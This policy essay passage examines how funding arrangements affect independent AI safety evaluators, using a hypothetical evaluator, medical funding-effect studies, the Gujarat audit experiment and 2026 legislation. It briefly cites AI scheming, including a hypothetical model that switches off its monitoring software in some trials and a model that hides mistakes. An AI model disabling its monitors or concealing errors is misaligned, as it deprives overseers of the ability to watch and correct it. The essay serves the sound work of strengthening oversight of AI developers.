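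A developer that sees a bad result coming could cancel the assessment before anyone can write it up. To protect against this, the contract can require the developer to pay the rest of the fee unless the assessor has broken the agreement, and can let the assessor publish what it has found so far. The developer can still withdraw the model, however, which would leave the remaining tests undone even if the assessor is paid in full.

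### A contract with all six terms

Cedar is a hypothetical evaluator with an annual income of $4 million. It agrees to test a developer's next model over eight months for $800,000, which is 20% of its income and within its own 25% cap. The developer pays half on signing and half after four months, whatever Cedar finds. If the developer ends the work early without good cause, it still owes the full fee. The developer has 30 days to identify confidential information in Cedar's draft. Cedar may then publish, with the developer's name and the fee on the first page.

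In the third month Cedar finds that the model switches off its monitoring software in 4 of 200 trials. The developer cancels the project. Under a contract that paid $100,000 a month and required one month's notice, Cedar would have received $400,000. Under this contract it receives the full $800,000, so it loses none of the agreed fee by reporting what it found.

The developer then asks Cedar to remove a description of the monitoring software and the figure of 2%. Cedar removes the description, which would have helped a competitor, and keeps the figure. When Cedar publishes the report, readers can't tell how good the monitoring software was, and the developer can point out that Cedar tested an early version of the model for only three months. The developer may even be right that the problem has gone. Cedar keeps its fee and its freedom to publish, but the public learns much less than it would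 have from the full eight months.

The six terms protect Cedar's income from the current contract, but much of the temptation to soften a harsh report comes from the prospect of another contract next year. Suppose Cedar had an 80% chance of a second contract at the same price, and the harsh report cut that to 40%. Its expected income would fall by 40% of $800,000, or $320,000. Without the second contract, it would save some of the cost of doing the work, though less if it had already hired people. A three-year contract would delay this pressure but also make the eventual renewal worth $2.4 million.

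### Whether evaluation helps the developers

Some people who want governments to prohibit the most dangerous AI development think evaluation benefits developers however good the contract is. A developer can advertise that outsiders tested its model, but may have no duty to hold the model back if the tests go badly. These critics also object that outsiders have to show a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show it is safe. And they think evaluation takes up money and talented people that could go towards campaigning for laws.

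Evaluators generally reply that a limited check is better than none. UK AISI, the government institute behind the Alignment Project, accepts that evaluations can't confidently assure anyone that a system is safe, but argues that they push companies to try harder and let outsiders verify companies' claims about their models. Evaluation could also make regulation easier, because a government can hardly prohibit a dangerous capability that nobody knows how to detect. Apollo said in 2024 that it wanted tests of a model's internal workings to become a useful "and eventually required" safety tool. The evaluators' reply is reasonable, but it depends on governments eventually imposing requirements.

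A group that works with developers can also warn the public about their products. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate about scheming in September 2026. According to Apollo's summary of his testimony, the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. This counts against the idea that commercial ties keep evaluators silent, but it is only limited evidence, because concern about undetected scheming benefits a company that sells monitoring. The evidence would be stronger if Apollo supported a rule that stopped its own clients from releasing a model.

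The critics' argument applies to METR as well as to Apollo, since a developer can advertise a free assessment as easily as one it paid for. If evaluation does help developers, that strengthens the case for making them pay for it. But a group that depends on assessment fees needs a steady supply of new models to assess, so it would have a financial reason to prefer laws that let developers release models after testing over laws that stop them from building the models.

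## The case for changing who pays the evaluator

METR refuses developers' money and Apollo accepts it with safeguards, but both policies assume that a developer that pays for an assessment also chooses who does it. Some people think most of the harm comes from letting the developer choose. If somebody else chose the evaluator, developers could pay for the work without buying influence over it.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses credit ratings to illustrate the danger. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another, so an agency that judged harshly lost business. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) agree in *Frontier AI Auditing* that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused trouble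 in other industries. They think a ban on tying auditors' pay to their findings is necessary but not enough, because the auditor still hopes for another contract.

Cedar, the invented evaluator, cut its chance of an $800,000 renewal from 80% to 40% by writing a harsh report. If an administrator awarded the next contract based on the quality of Cedar's work, the chance would stay at 80% and Cedar would avoid the expected loss of $320,000. The best-known evidence that this arrangement works in practice is an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

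Choosing the evaluator is only one of the powers that matter. A developer that lost it could still sack the evaluator halfway through or keep the report private. The table shows who would usually hold each power under four designs.

| Design | Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who can dismiss it | Who owns the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | Developers, by choice | An intermediary | The intermediary | The evaluator or the intermediary |
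| Compulsory levy | Developers, by law | A committee independent of developers | The fund's administrator, or the body that licenses evaluators | The evaluator, which must share it with the licensing body |
| Government payer | Taxpayers | A public agency | The agency | The agency |
| Insurer or customer | Whoever requires the audit, or the developer at their request | Whoever requires it, or the developer | Whoever signed the contract | Whoever signed the contract |

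### A pooled industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first capital. The fund would act as an intermediary between each developer and the people who assess it.

The Forum already has a pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, which began in 2023 with more than $10 million from companies and philanthropies. That total doesn't show how much each company gave. The fund makes research grants and doesn't assign evaluators to particular models. The Forum now manages the fund directly, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed the Forum's founding companies would have to ask the Forum for the next grant.

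The Alignment Project, in which the UK AI Security Institute picks the projects that OpenAI helps to fund, is a reasonable model for research grants. It is less clear that this model would work for evaluations, which have to fit a developer's release schedule and need the developer's cooperation.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is an example from outside AI. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry fund it jointly, and its research and review committees judge projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. Carmakers pay for research that could lead to stricter limits on their products, but they don't choose the researchers. The public money also makes it harder for carmakers to close the institute by withdrawing theirs.

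### A compulsory levy

A levy works like a pooled fund that developers can't refuse to join. Kalkar and colleagues propose one for independent verification organisations, which are licensed private bodies that check whether AI systems meet set requirements. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

1. A law obliges developers to pay in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much assessment their models need.
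2. An administrator collects the money. Neither developers nor evaluators have any part in governing it.
3. Licensed evaluators submit plans for an assessment. A committee rules out those without the necessary expertise or security, and only then compares costs.
4. The committee assigns an evaluator. The developer can object to a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but can't choose a replacement.
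5. The administrator pays the evaluator as it completes agreed stages of the work. The fee doesn't rise if the model passes, or if the evaluator finds more faults.
6. The evaluator sends its findings to the developer and the licensing body and, where necessary, to a regulator or court.

The scheme also sets aside a reserve for repeat tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block these tests. An evaluator that wrote a lenient report would therefore risk having another evaluator check it. The scheme's plan for informing the public includes a budget for publishing aggregate findings, which would help a legislator understand how the industry is doing but not decide about a particular model.

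Kalkar and colleagues draw on two American precedents. Public companies and broker-dealers face legal action if they don't pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that Congress created after Enron. Drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. Both show that a government can make an industry pay for its own supervision. But the accounting fees pay for inspections of auditors, and companies still hire their own auditors. Drug companies also still pay for most of the trials that the agency reviews. Neither is a precedent for the most ambitious part of the proposal, which is to have a fund choose and pay the private evaluators.

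The money might be easy to find. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could support many more auditors. If developers' combined revenue were $100 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, about seven times what METR received in contributions in 2024.

### A government payer

A government can also employ evaluators directly. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues, which makes it much larger than METR or Apollo. They add that it publishes more about its methods and findings than most government evaluators, though still a limited amount. A developer can't cut the institute's budget or dismiss its staff, but it can be less cooperative the next time the institute wants to test a model before release.

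The state could also order an assessment and bill the company. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The firm always pays, but either the regulator or the firm may appoint the expert. An AI law that copied this system would need to specify who appoints the expert, because the firm loses that choice only if the regulator makes the appointment.

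### Insurers and customers

Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so Brundage and colleagues consider them natural clients for auditors. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage expects insurers could demand an independent evaluation before they cover an AI company or a business that relies heavily on AI. Large businesses could also make an audit a condition of buying a model, and neither route needs a new law.

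However, an insurer cares only about the losses it would have to pay for. If an audit would cut the chance of a $20 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, it would be worth $100 million to society. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million would save an expected $2.5 million, and wouldn't spend more than that on the audit. An insurer that excludes AI accidents from its policies would spend nothing. Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests for such exclusions.

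In information security, many business customers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor describes the supplier's security controls. Some leading AI developers commission these reports. But the supplier normally chooses and pays the auditor, so customer demand for audits doesn't solve this conflict of interest unless customers also insist on a say in who carries them out.

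### AVERI's proposals and its donors

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years, including as a policy researcher, and left in October 2024. In January 2026 he announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of leading AI companies (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). AVERI is mainly a think tank, but it also plans pilot audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* came out at the same time, with co-authors from METR, Apollo, Transluce and many other organisations.

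The paper makes several proposals to keep auditors independent:

- Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else involved should disclose theirs.
- Audit firms should avoid relying on any one client for a material share of revenue, and should keep auditing separate from consulting.
- People who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, should have to wait before they work on an audit.
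- Standard contract terms should make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor.

The paper accepts that some of these rules may need to be relaxed. Because there are so few developers to audit, it suggests that AI auditors may need a higher limit on fees from one client than the 10% or 15% common in financial auditing. It also suggests that experts who recently left a developer could work on a narrow part of an audit led by someone else. These exceptions are sensible while the field is small, but they weaken the rules where evaluators are most dependent on developers.

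The paper criticises the present system but does not yet recommend a replacement. It discusses paying evaluators with money from insurers, regulators' funds, customers or levies, but finds little evidence on how well these options work. It calls for urgent research and for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists Coefficient Giving, the policy nonprofit Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company and several current and former employees of AI developers among AVERI's funders. The current employees are not executives, and no donor provides a majority of the funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered AVERI credits to use their models.

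METR refuses gifts from developers' employees, whereas Brundage presents such gifts as a point in AVERI's favour. He said that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. An employee who wanted her company to escape scrutiny would be unlikely to fund a campaign for compulsory audits. The gifts also matter less at a think tank than they would at METR, which assesses the donors' employers. But AVERI helps to write the standards for those assessments, and an employee with shares in a large developer might prefer rules that it can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't. The donor list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much the employees gave in total.

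Other donors also have an interest in AVERI's conclusions. The AI Underwriting Company, an insurer, could gain if insurers became the main clients for audits, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. The argument for insurers may still be right, but readers have reason to want support for it from people who don't sell insurance.

### AEF-1

AVERI, METR, Transluce, SecureBio and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum terms for outside evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, payment under the standard should not depend on the results, and evaluators are required to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Evaluators should also choose their own methods under the standard, so that a developer can't limit them to checking what it has already measured.

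AEF-1 makes evaluators disclose financial dependence, so it presumably allows them to have it. It therefore seems closer to the case for accepting money under published terms than to the case for changing who pays. This is understandable, since a group of evaluators can regulate its own members but cannot tax developers. Brundage, whose staff helped write AEF-1, calls it an early "bronze standard". He would like a body like the PCAOB that could impose fines or withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

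### What the 2026 measures say about payment

Illinois went furthest in requiring audits. Under its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues describe the auditors as independent, qualified third parties and mention no levy or central fund in their summary. Unless the state provides one, developers will presumably hire and pay the auditors themselves.

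California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to write criteria by the start of 2028 for recognising independent verification organisations. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), such an organisation may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the party it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the findings. The agency must also consider whether the organisation is free of the assessed party's control, including any operational or management dependence. Recognised organisations must report relevant changes in their funding every year, and the agency must consider conflicts of interest when it decides how to suspend or remove them.

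These terms are close to Apollo's own policy. The reference to market rates should rule out a fee large enough to amount to a bribe, although a market with so few buyers and sellers may not have an obvious rate. The law doesn't require any developer to hire an evaluator, so a developer that dislikes the available evaluators can choose none of them.

Fathom, one of AVERI's funders, was the source of SB 813, according to an analysis of an earlier version of the bill (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". California's answer is to supervise the evaluators while developers keep paying them. That could work if the agency inspects their reports closely and is willing to withdraw recognition from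 evaluators that go easy on clients.

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. Auditors must register by 2029. A public registry would let a developer's critics see who the auditors are, but registration does not change who hires them.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than either state's measures. It is a one-page voluntary document, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It includes a pledge to use an outside auditor but doesn't specify who should pay for one, so a developer could keep the pledge by choosing and paying the auditor itself.

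In July 2026, a Republican and a Democrat introduced a stricter proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act. It would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses. Compulsory assessments would give evaluators steadier work, but if developers can still choose among the licensed evaluators, they can favour the most lenient one.

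### The dispute over who will fund evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work at Anthropic to test its safeguards and models. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". METR and other nonprofits planned to fund similar pilots there themselves.

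Developers could start a pooled fund without waiting for a law, but each has a reason to let the others go first. A company that joins gives up control over its evaluators while its competitors keep theirs. A law would remove this disadvantage by binding every developer. OpenAI has said it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments, and one of its executives told a sponsor of the FRONTIER AI Act that the company supported the bill's provision on verification organisations. But support for compulsory assessment doesn't commit OpenAI to a levy, and Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

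Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model, and that the test of independence is whether an auditor would lose its business after an unfavourable report. A donor-funded evaluator such as METR may do well on that test for as long as its donors keep funding it.

### Slow money, political control and exit

A central fund may be too slow. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, and a committee that took three months to compare bids would finish long after the release. The fund could avoid this delay by assigning each developer an evaluator in advance, perhaps for two years, and then rotating them. Paying the fees in advance would also help. The laws will still take time, and by 2028 the evaluators with the most experience may be the ones that developers chose and paid in 2026. A new fund would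 then have little choice but to hire them.

Even a fund that acts quickly can't choose well when there are few evaluators. If only one group has the expertise to test a model for biological risks, whoever makes the selection will pick that group. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work in dedicated safety evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the levy on training and new entrants. That should eventually help, but a fund would have to start before there was much competition among evaluators.

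Political control is a more serious problem. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign competitors may not welcome a damaging report, and it can punish the evaluator by cutting its budget. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to put the body that licenses evaluators outside government, partly to protect it from political changes and public-sector salary caps. They would still have a publicly accountable body approve the fund's budget and fees, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the PCAOB. Politicians could still exert control through that body. The commission removed the PCAOB's chair in 2021, even though a levy funded the board.

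Evaluators could also come to fear a central payer. If one fund supplied most of every evaluator's income, none would find it easy to criticise how the fund chose its contractors. Some evaluators should therefore keep other sources of money, including philanthropy, even if a levy works well.

Voluntary funds are also weak because developers can leave them. Suppose four developers each give $10 million a year to a fund that supports ten evaluators equally. If one developer leaves after a harsh report, every evaluator loses $1 million a year, a quarter of its grant. The evaluator that wrote the report is still better off than if that developer had been its only client, but the other nine lose money over a report they didn't write, and the fund's administrator has a reason to avoid evaluators who might cause another departure.

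A trust can delay this threat. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, which started with $130 million to cover six years. Board members have contracts with the trust, and ending one requires the consent of trustees who serve fixed terms. Meta therefore can't take the money back or sack a member for an unwelcome ruling. But the board can't continue unless Meta tops up the trust, so the company's influence grows as the money runs down.

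A levy stops a developer from dropping an evaluator it dislikes, because it owes the fee regardless. But a levy doesn't give the evaluator access to the developer's unreleased models or internal records, so a law that takes away the developer's choice of evaluator would also have to require that access.

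## Whether payment changes what researchers report

Setting up a levy and refusing developers' money both take a lot of effort, which is easier to justify if payment affects what evaluators report. Researchers in medicine have looked for decades for a funding effect, a measured tendency for sponsored research to favour its sponsor, and have usually found one. They are less sure what causes it, and something that biases drug trials might not bias AI evaluations.

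### Influence without fraud

A payer can affect what the public learns even if every researcher it pays is honest. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), on the best-known medical review of the subject, lists several ways this can happen, from how a sponsor frames the question to the "spin" in the conclusions. In AI evaluation, a developer could choose the question or the method, withhold results, or hire people likely to agree with it.

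The simplest way for a funder to influence what researchers report is to choose the question. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator to test whether its model helps people make biological weapons, but never asks whether lonely users become dependent on it. Even if the evaluator does excellent work on weapons, the public learns nothing about dependence. There is some evidence of a similar pattern in food research. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of them focused on physical inactivity as a health risk, and only 10% on highly processed food.

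A sponsor's choice of method can also produce an accurate but misleading answer. In a 2006 overview of clinical trials, described in the same article, most company-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, with another of the company's products or with a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial could show a doctor that the drug worked, but not whether a competitor's drug worked better. Suppose, similarly, that an AI model breaks into a test network on 2% of its attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will report a 2% success rate, while one who allows 100 independent attempts will report that the model gets in at least once about 87% of the time. Both figures are correct, but a developer that pays for only a few days of testing makes the lower one more likely.

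A developer could also commission ten honest assessments and release only the seven that it liked. Someone who read all seven would think too well of the company's models, even though the assessments contained no false statements. This case is also hypothetical, but OpenAI's published contract terms allow it.

Hiring evaluators whose views already suit the developer is the hardest of these to detect. Suppose three honest evaluators disagree about how worrying it is when a model hides a mistake. If a developer hires the one who worries least, the paid reports will be biased even though that evaluator is independent and reports exactly what they believe. A conflict-of-interest policy can't prevent this, because the bias comes from the choice of evaluator rather than from anything the evaluator does.

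Research on social media suggests that company support can be concentrated among a small share of researchers. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, counted the years in which four technology companies had funded or worked with each of 1,210 authors published in leading journals. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. This would be expected if companies favoured agreeable researchers, but they might simply favour prominent ones.

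### Drug trials

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. Andreas Lundh and four colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017 for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

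Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to have results showing that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to have a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would have favourable results and 67% would have favourable conclusions. Lundh and his colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They could say little about harms, since only four papers compared them and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

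The review's conclusion that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results is stronger than its evidence allows, because nobody assigned sponsors to products at random. A company that has already studied a drug for years may pay for large trials only when it expects the drug to work. Its trials would then succeed more often even if it ran them perfectly.

The review also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies were less likely to agree with their own results, with a ratio of 0.83. If the only difference were that companies had better drugs, their results would be better, but their conclusions should match those results as often as anyone else's. The mismatch suggests that some authors described their findings more generously than the data justified. However, only six papers measured this agreement, and the interval reached 0.98, so the evidence is not conclusive.

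Differences in quality, as measured by ordinary checks, did not explain the funding effect. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard measures of sound method and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who is getting the treatment. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* describes a similar pattern, in which differences in quality did not sufficiently explain why industry studies reached such different conclusions. This suggests that an expert who finds nothing wrong with the method of a paid AI evaluation still cannot safely ignore who paid for it.

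The effect also seems to vary with how much of the money comes from industry. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of the trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Public funders may have restrained the companies, or they may have joined trials whose outcome was less certain.

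*Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of trials in hand surgery, found no statistically significant funding effect, but it seems more likely that the sample was too small to detect the usual effect than that hand surgery is an exception. The main outcome was positive in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones. The first figure is 1.26 times the second, almost exactly the ratio in the Cochrane review.

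### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Cochrane review can't show what would happen if the same researchers worked for a different payer. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat comes much closer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants around two cities over two years. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers kept that system for 240 plants and changed it for the other 233, which they picked at random. For those plants:

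- The researchers assigned the auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, technicians also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed compliance with the legal limit. For particulates, the fine solids in smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the technicians found that 59% did. The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Plants under it also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because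 they expected the regulator to learn how much they polluted.

Random assignment makes it very likely that the new system caused these changes. Duflo and colleagues also compared reports from several audit firms that worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported more truthfully under the new system, which suggests that it did not simply attract more honest people.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the payer. The researchers introduced the assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, and say they can't separate the effects. They did find some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonuses helped. The higher fee probably did little by itself. They estimated that doing the audits properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the average fee rose by only 21,000, so an auditor who cared only about money could have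 kept the extra and gone on inventing readings. They also argue that the parts depend on each other, since without repeat readings a plant could quietly bribe its assigned auditor. The experiment therefore supports a levy with independent checks more strongly than a levy alone.

It also gives mixed evidence about published terms. Gujarat already had strict rules. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Most control plants got a flattering audit anyway. But the regulator barely checked the reports it received, so the failure is stronger evidence against unenforced rules than against rules in general.

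Much of the misconduct was fabrication, which goes well beyond the honest kinds of influence described above. Plants that kept the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was usually less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors evidently hadn't taken them.

### Bond ratings

The third case isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat case does. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to test whether the payer affected ratings, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

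While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, according to Jiang and colleagues. This cut the interest on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

Because Moody's rated the same bonds, a general improvement in the economy can't explain the increase. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. An unrelated change at S&P in 1974 would be unlikely to produce that pattern. One agency's switch is a small basis for a general rule, but Duflo and colleagues cite a more recent comparison of two agencies with a similar result. The agency that charged issuers gave higher ratings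 than the one that charged investors, and the gap was wider when the agency paid by issuers plausibly had more business at stake.

The best objection is that the higher ratings may have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting default after they began to charge issuers. Perhaps issuers shared more information with agencies they paid, or the fees funded more analysts. On this reading, S&P's earlier ratings were too harsh, and payment helped correct them.

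Both accounts could be partly true, since an agency can become both better informed and more generous. An AI evaluator that accepts a contract might similarly get more time with a model and a fuller explanation of its safeguards. Its report could then be more useful than an unpaid group's, but also more favourable to the developer than it should be.

### How well the evidence transfers to AI

Alignment organisations differ from drug researchers, pollution auditors and rating agencies in several ways, some of which could make payment more likely to change what they report and some less likely.

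AI evaluators have few possible clients. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year, so a team with a full load would lose about 7% of its work if one plant left. An evaluator with four equal clients would lose 25%, which makes softening a report more tempting. But developers also have few evaluators to choose from. In the Gujarat sample, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, so a plant could look for a lenient one. The selection of lenient evaluators should therefore be a smaller problem in AI for now, but it could become a larger one as the field grows.

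Measures of scheming are also more open to argument than measures of pollution. Gujarat's limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and an auditor who wrote down 140 when the instrument showed 200 was lying. There is no such limit for scheming, so an evaluator has to decide which behaviours count, how hard to look for them and whether to call 4 cases in 200 "rare" or "concerning". These judgements leave more room for bias and make bias harder to prove. They also make the Gujarat remedy difficult to copy, because nobody can pay an evaluator for accuracy without knowing the right answer.

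In Gujarat, technicians typically repeated a reading about ten days after the auditor's visit. Outsiders can't repeat an evaluator's tests on a model that the developer hasn't released. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology differs from most other global scientific problems in this respect, since the companies that governments might regulate also generate and control the data. Releasing the model provides a partial check, because an evaluator that said it couldn't do something will look foolish if users get it to do so a month later. But users can't check claims about a company's internal monitoring or about how a model behaved during training.

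The main reason for optimism is the researchers' motives. Many chose alignment work because they think AI could be extremely dangerous, and some could earn more at a developer, so they seem very unlikely to fabricate results for a fee. Their sense of mission protects less against subtler influence. A developer can still choose the research question or hire whichever group worries least about AI. The mission can even give a group a reason to go easy on a client, because a group that believes its access helps prevent disasters will badly want to keep it.

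Developers' motives also differ from those of the Gujarat plants, many of which apparently wanted a certificate as cheaply as possible. A developer about to release a model may want to know what is wrong with it, since a dangerous fault could drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit. That should make private reports to the developer fairly honest, but it has much less effect on the honesty of the version the public reads.

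Together, these differences make fabrication on the Gujarat scale unlikely among today's evaluators. But biased questions, methods and wording seem at least as likely as in drug trials, where regulators and competitors have had decades to learn what to look for.

### Studies of AI research

No published study appears to isolate the effect of payment on what AI evaluators report. Several recent studies address closely related questions, mostly by counting papers.

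The closest evidence on whether payment changes which questions researchers choose comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people use them. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation or medical and financial uses, so the companies' incentives can't be the whole explanation for the neglect of these topics. The study compares researchers by employer, and an outside group with a contract may behave quite differently from a company's own staff.

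Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a larger difference in social media research. About half of the 295 articles they examined had ties to a technology company. The proportion was higher among articles about users who share misinformation, and much lower among articles about how the platforms work. Companies presumably prefer research on careless users to research on faults in their products, but the researchers could not show that money led anyone to switch topics.

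On choice of method, *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed 104,226 scientific papers that cite AI models. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits from companies were less likely to rely on models that anyone can download. Free credits may lead scientists to use a company's closed models, or scientists who already want those models may be more likely to apply for credits. For alignment organisations, the important distinction is between cash from companies and cash from philanthropies. The study is of little help there because its "private" category includes both companies such as Google and OpenAI and philanthropies such as Open Philanthropy.

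Other large studies measure how common or influential company-backed research is. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found at least one company-affiliated author on 27.65% of 58,687 papers about language processing, and suggested checking whether such papers present their findings differently. These figures don't show that company money biases AI research, but they imply that any such bias reaches many readers.

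A good test would have paid and unpaid groups assess the same models with the same access. Comparing Apollo's past reports with METR's would not isolate the effect of payment, because the two organisations ask different questions and probably attract different people. The field may also be too small for a good test. If half of unpaid reports were favourable, and payment had the same effect on results as in the Cochrane review, researchers would need about 210 reports of each kind, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With so few evaluation organisations, that many comparable reports could take years to accumulate.

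### Paid reports that embarrass the payer

The scheming tests that OpenAI and Apollo published in 2025 are weaker evidence in defence of paid evaluation than they seem. Defenders can cite them among the reports that were awkward for the companies involved, but the work may not have been a paid assessment, and OpenAI could soften the news by announcing a possible remedy at the same time.

Even a clear case of an evaluator reporting against its funder would prove only that the funder did not control it completely. In the sample of most-cited drug trials, 24 of the 303 with only industry funding failed to favour the sponsor's product. Each of those 24 could be cited as evidence that companies don't control their researchers, yet medicine is the field with the best-documented funding effect. Gujarat is a starker example. Auditors whom the plants had chosen and paid reported that 7% of plants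 broke the particulate limit, while the technicians found that 59% did. A defender of the system could still have cited the auditors' reports of violations as proof of its integrity.

Outsiders usually see only the harsh reports a group published, not the ones it would have published without the payment. Suppose Cedar, the invented evaluator, has written 20 reports for clients, 4 of them harsh. If 4 would also have been harsh without the payment, there is no bias. If 8 would have been harsh, Cedar has softened half of them. The public record is the same in both cases.

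Developers also have some influence over which embarrassing reports appear. A company may willingly publish a moderately bad result to look candid, but still hold back a very bad one. If developers had to list every assessment publicly before it began, outsiders could at least count the reports that never came out.

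## Whether disclosure protects trust

Groups that take money from AI developers often respond to suspicion by disclosing who funded them. The best-documented case of late disclosure is Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, a fixed set of mathematics problems on which researchers compare AI models. Critics made several separate complaints, and earlier disclosure would have addressed only some of them.

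### How the funding came out

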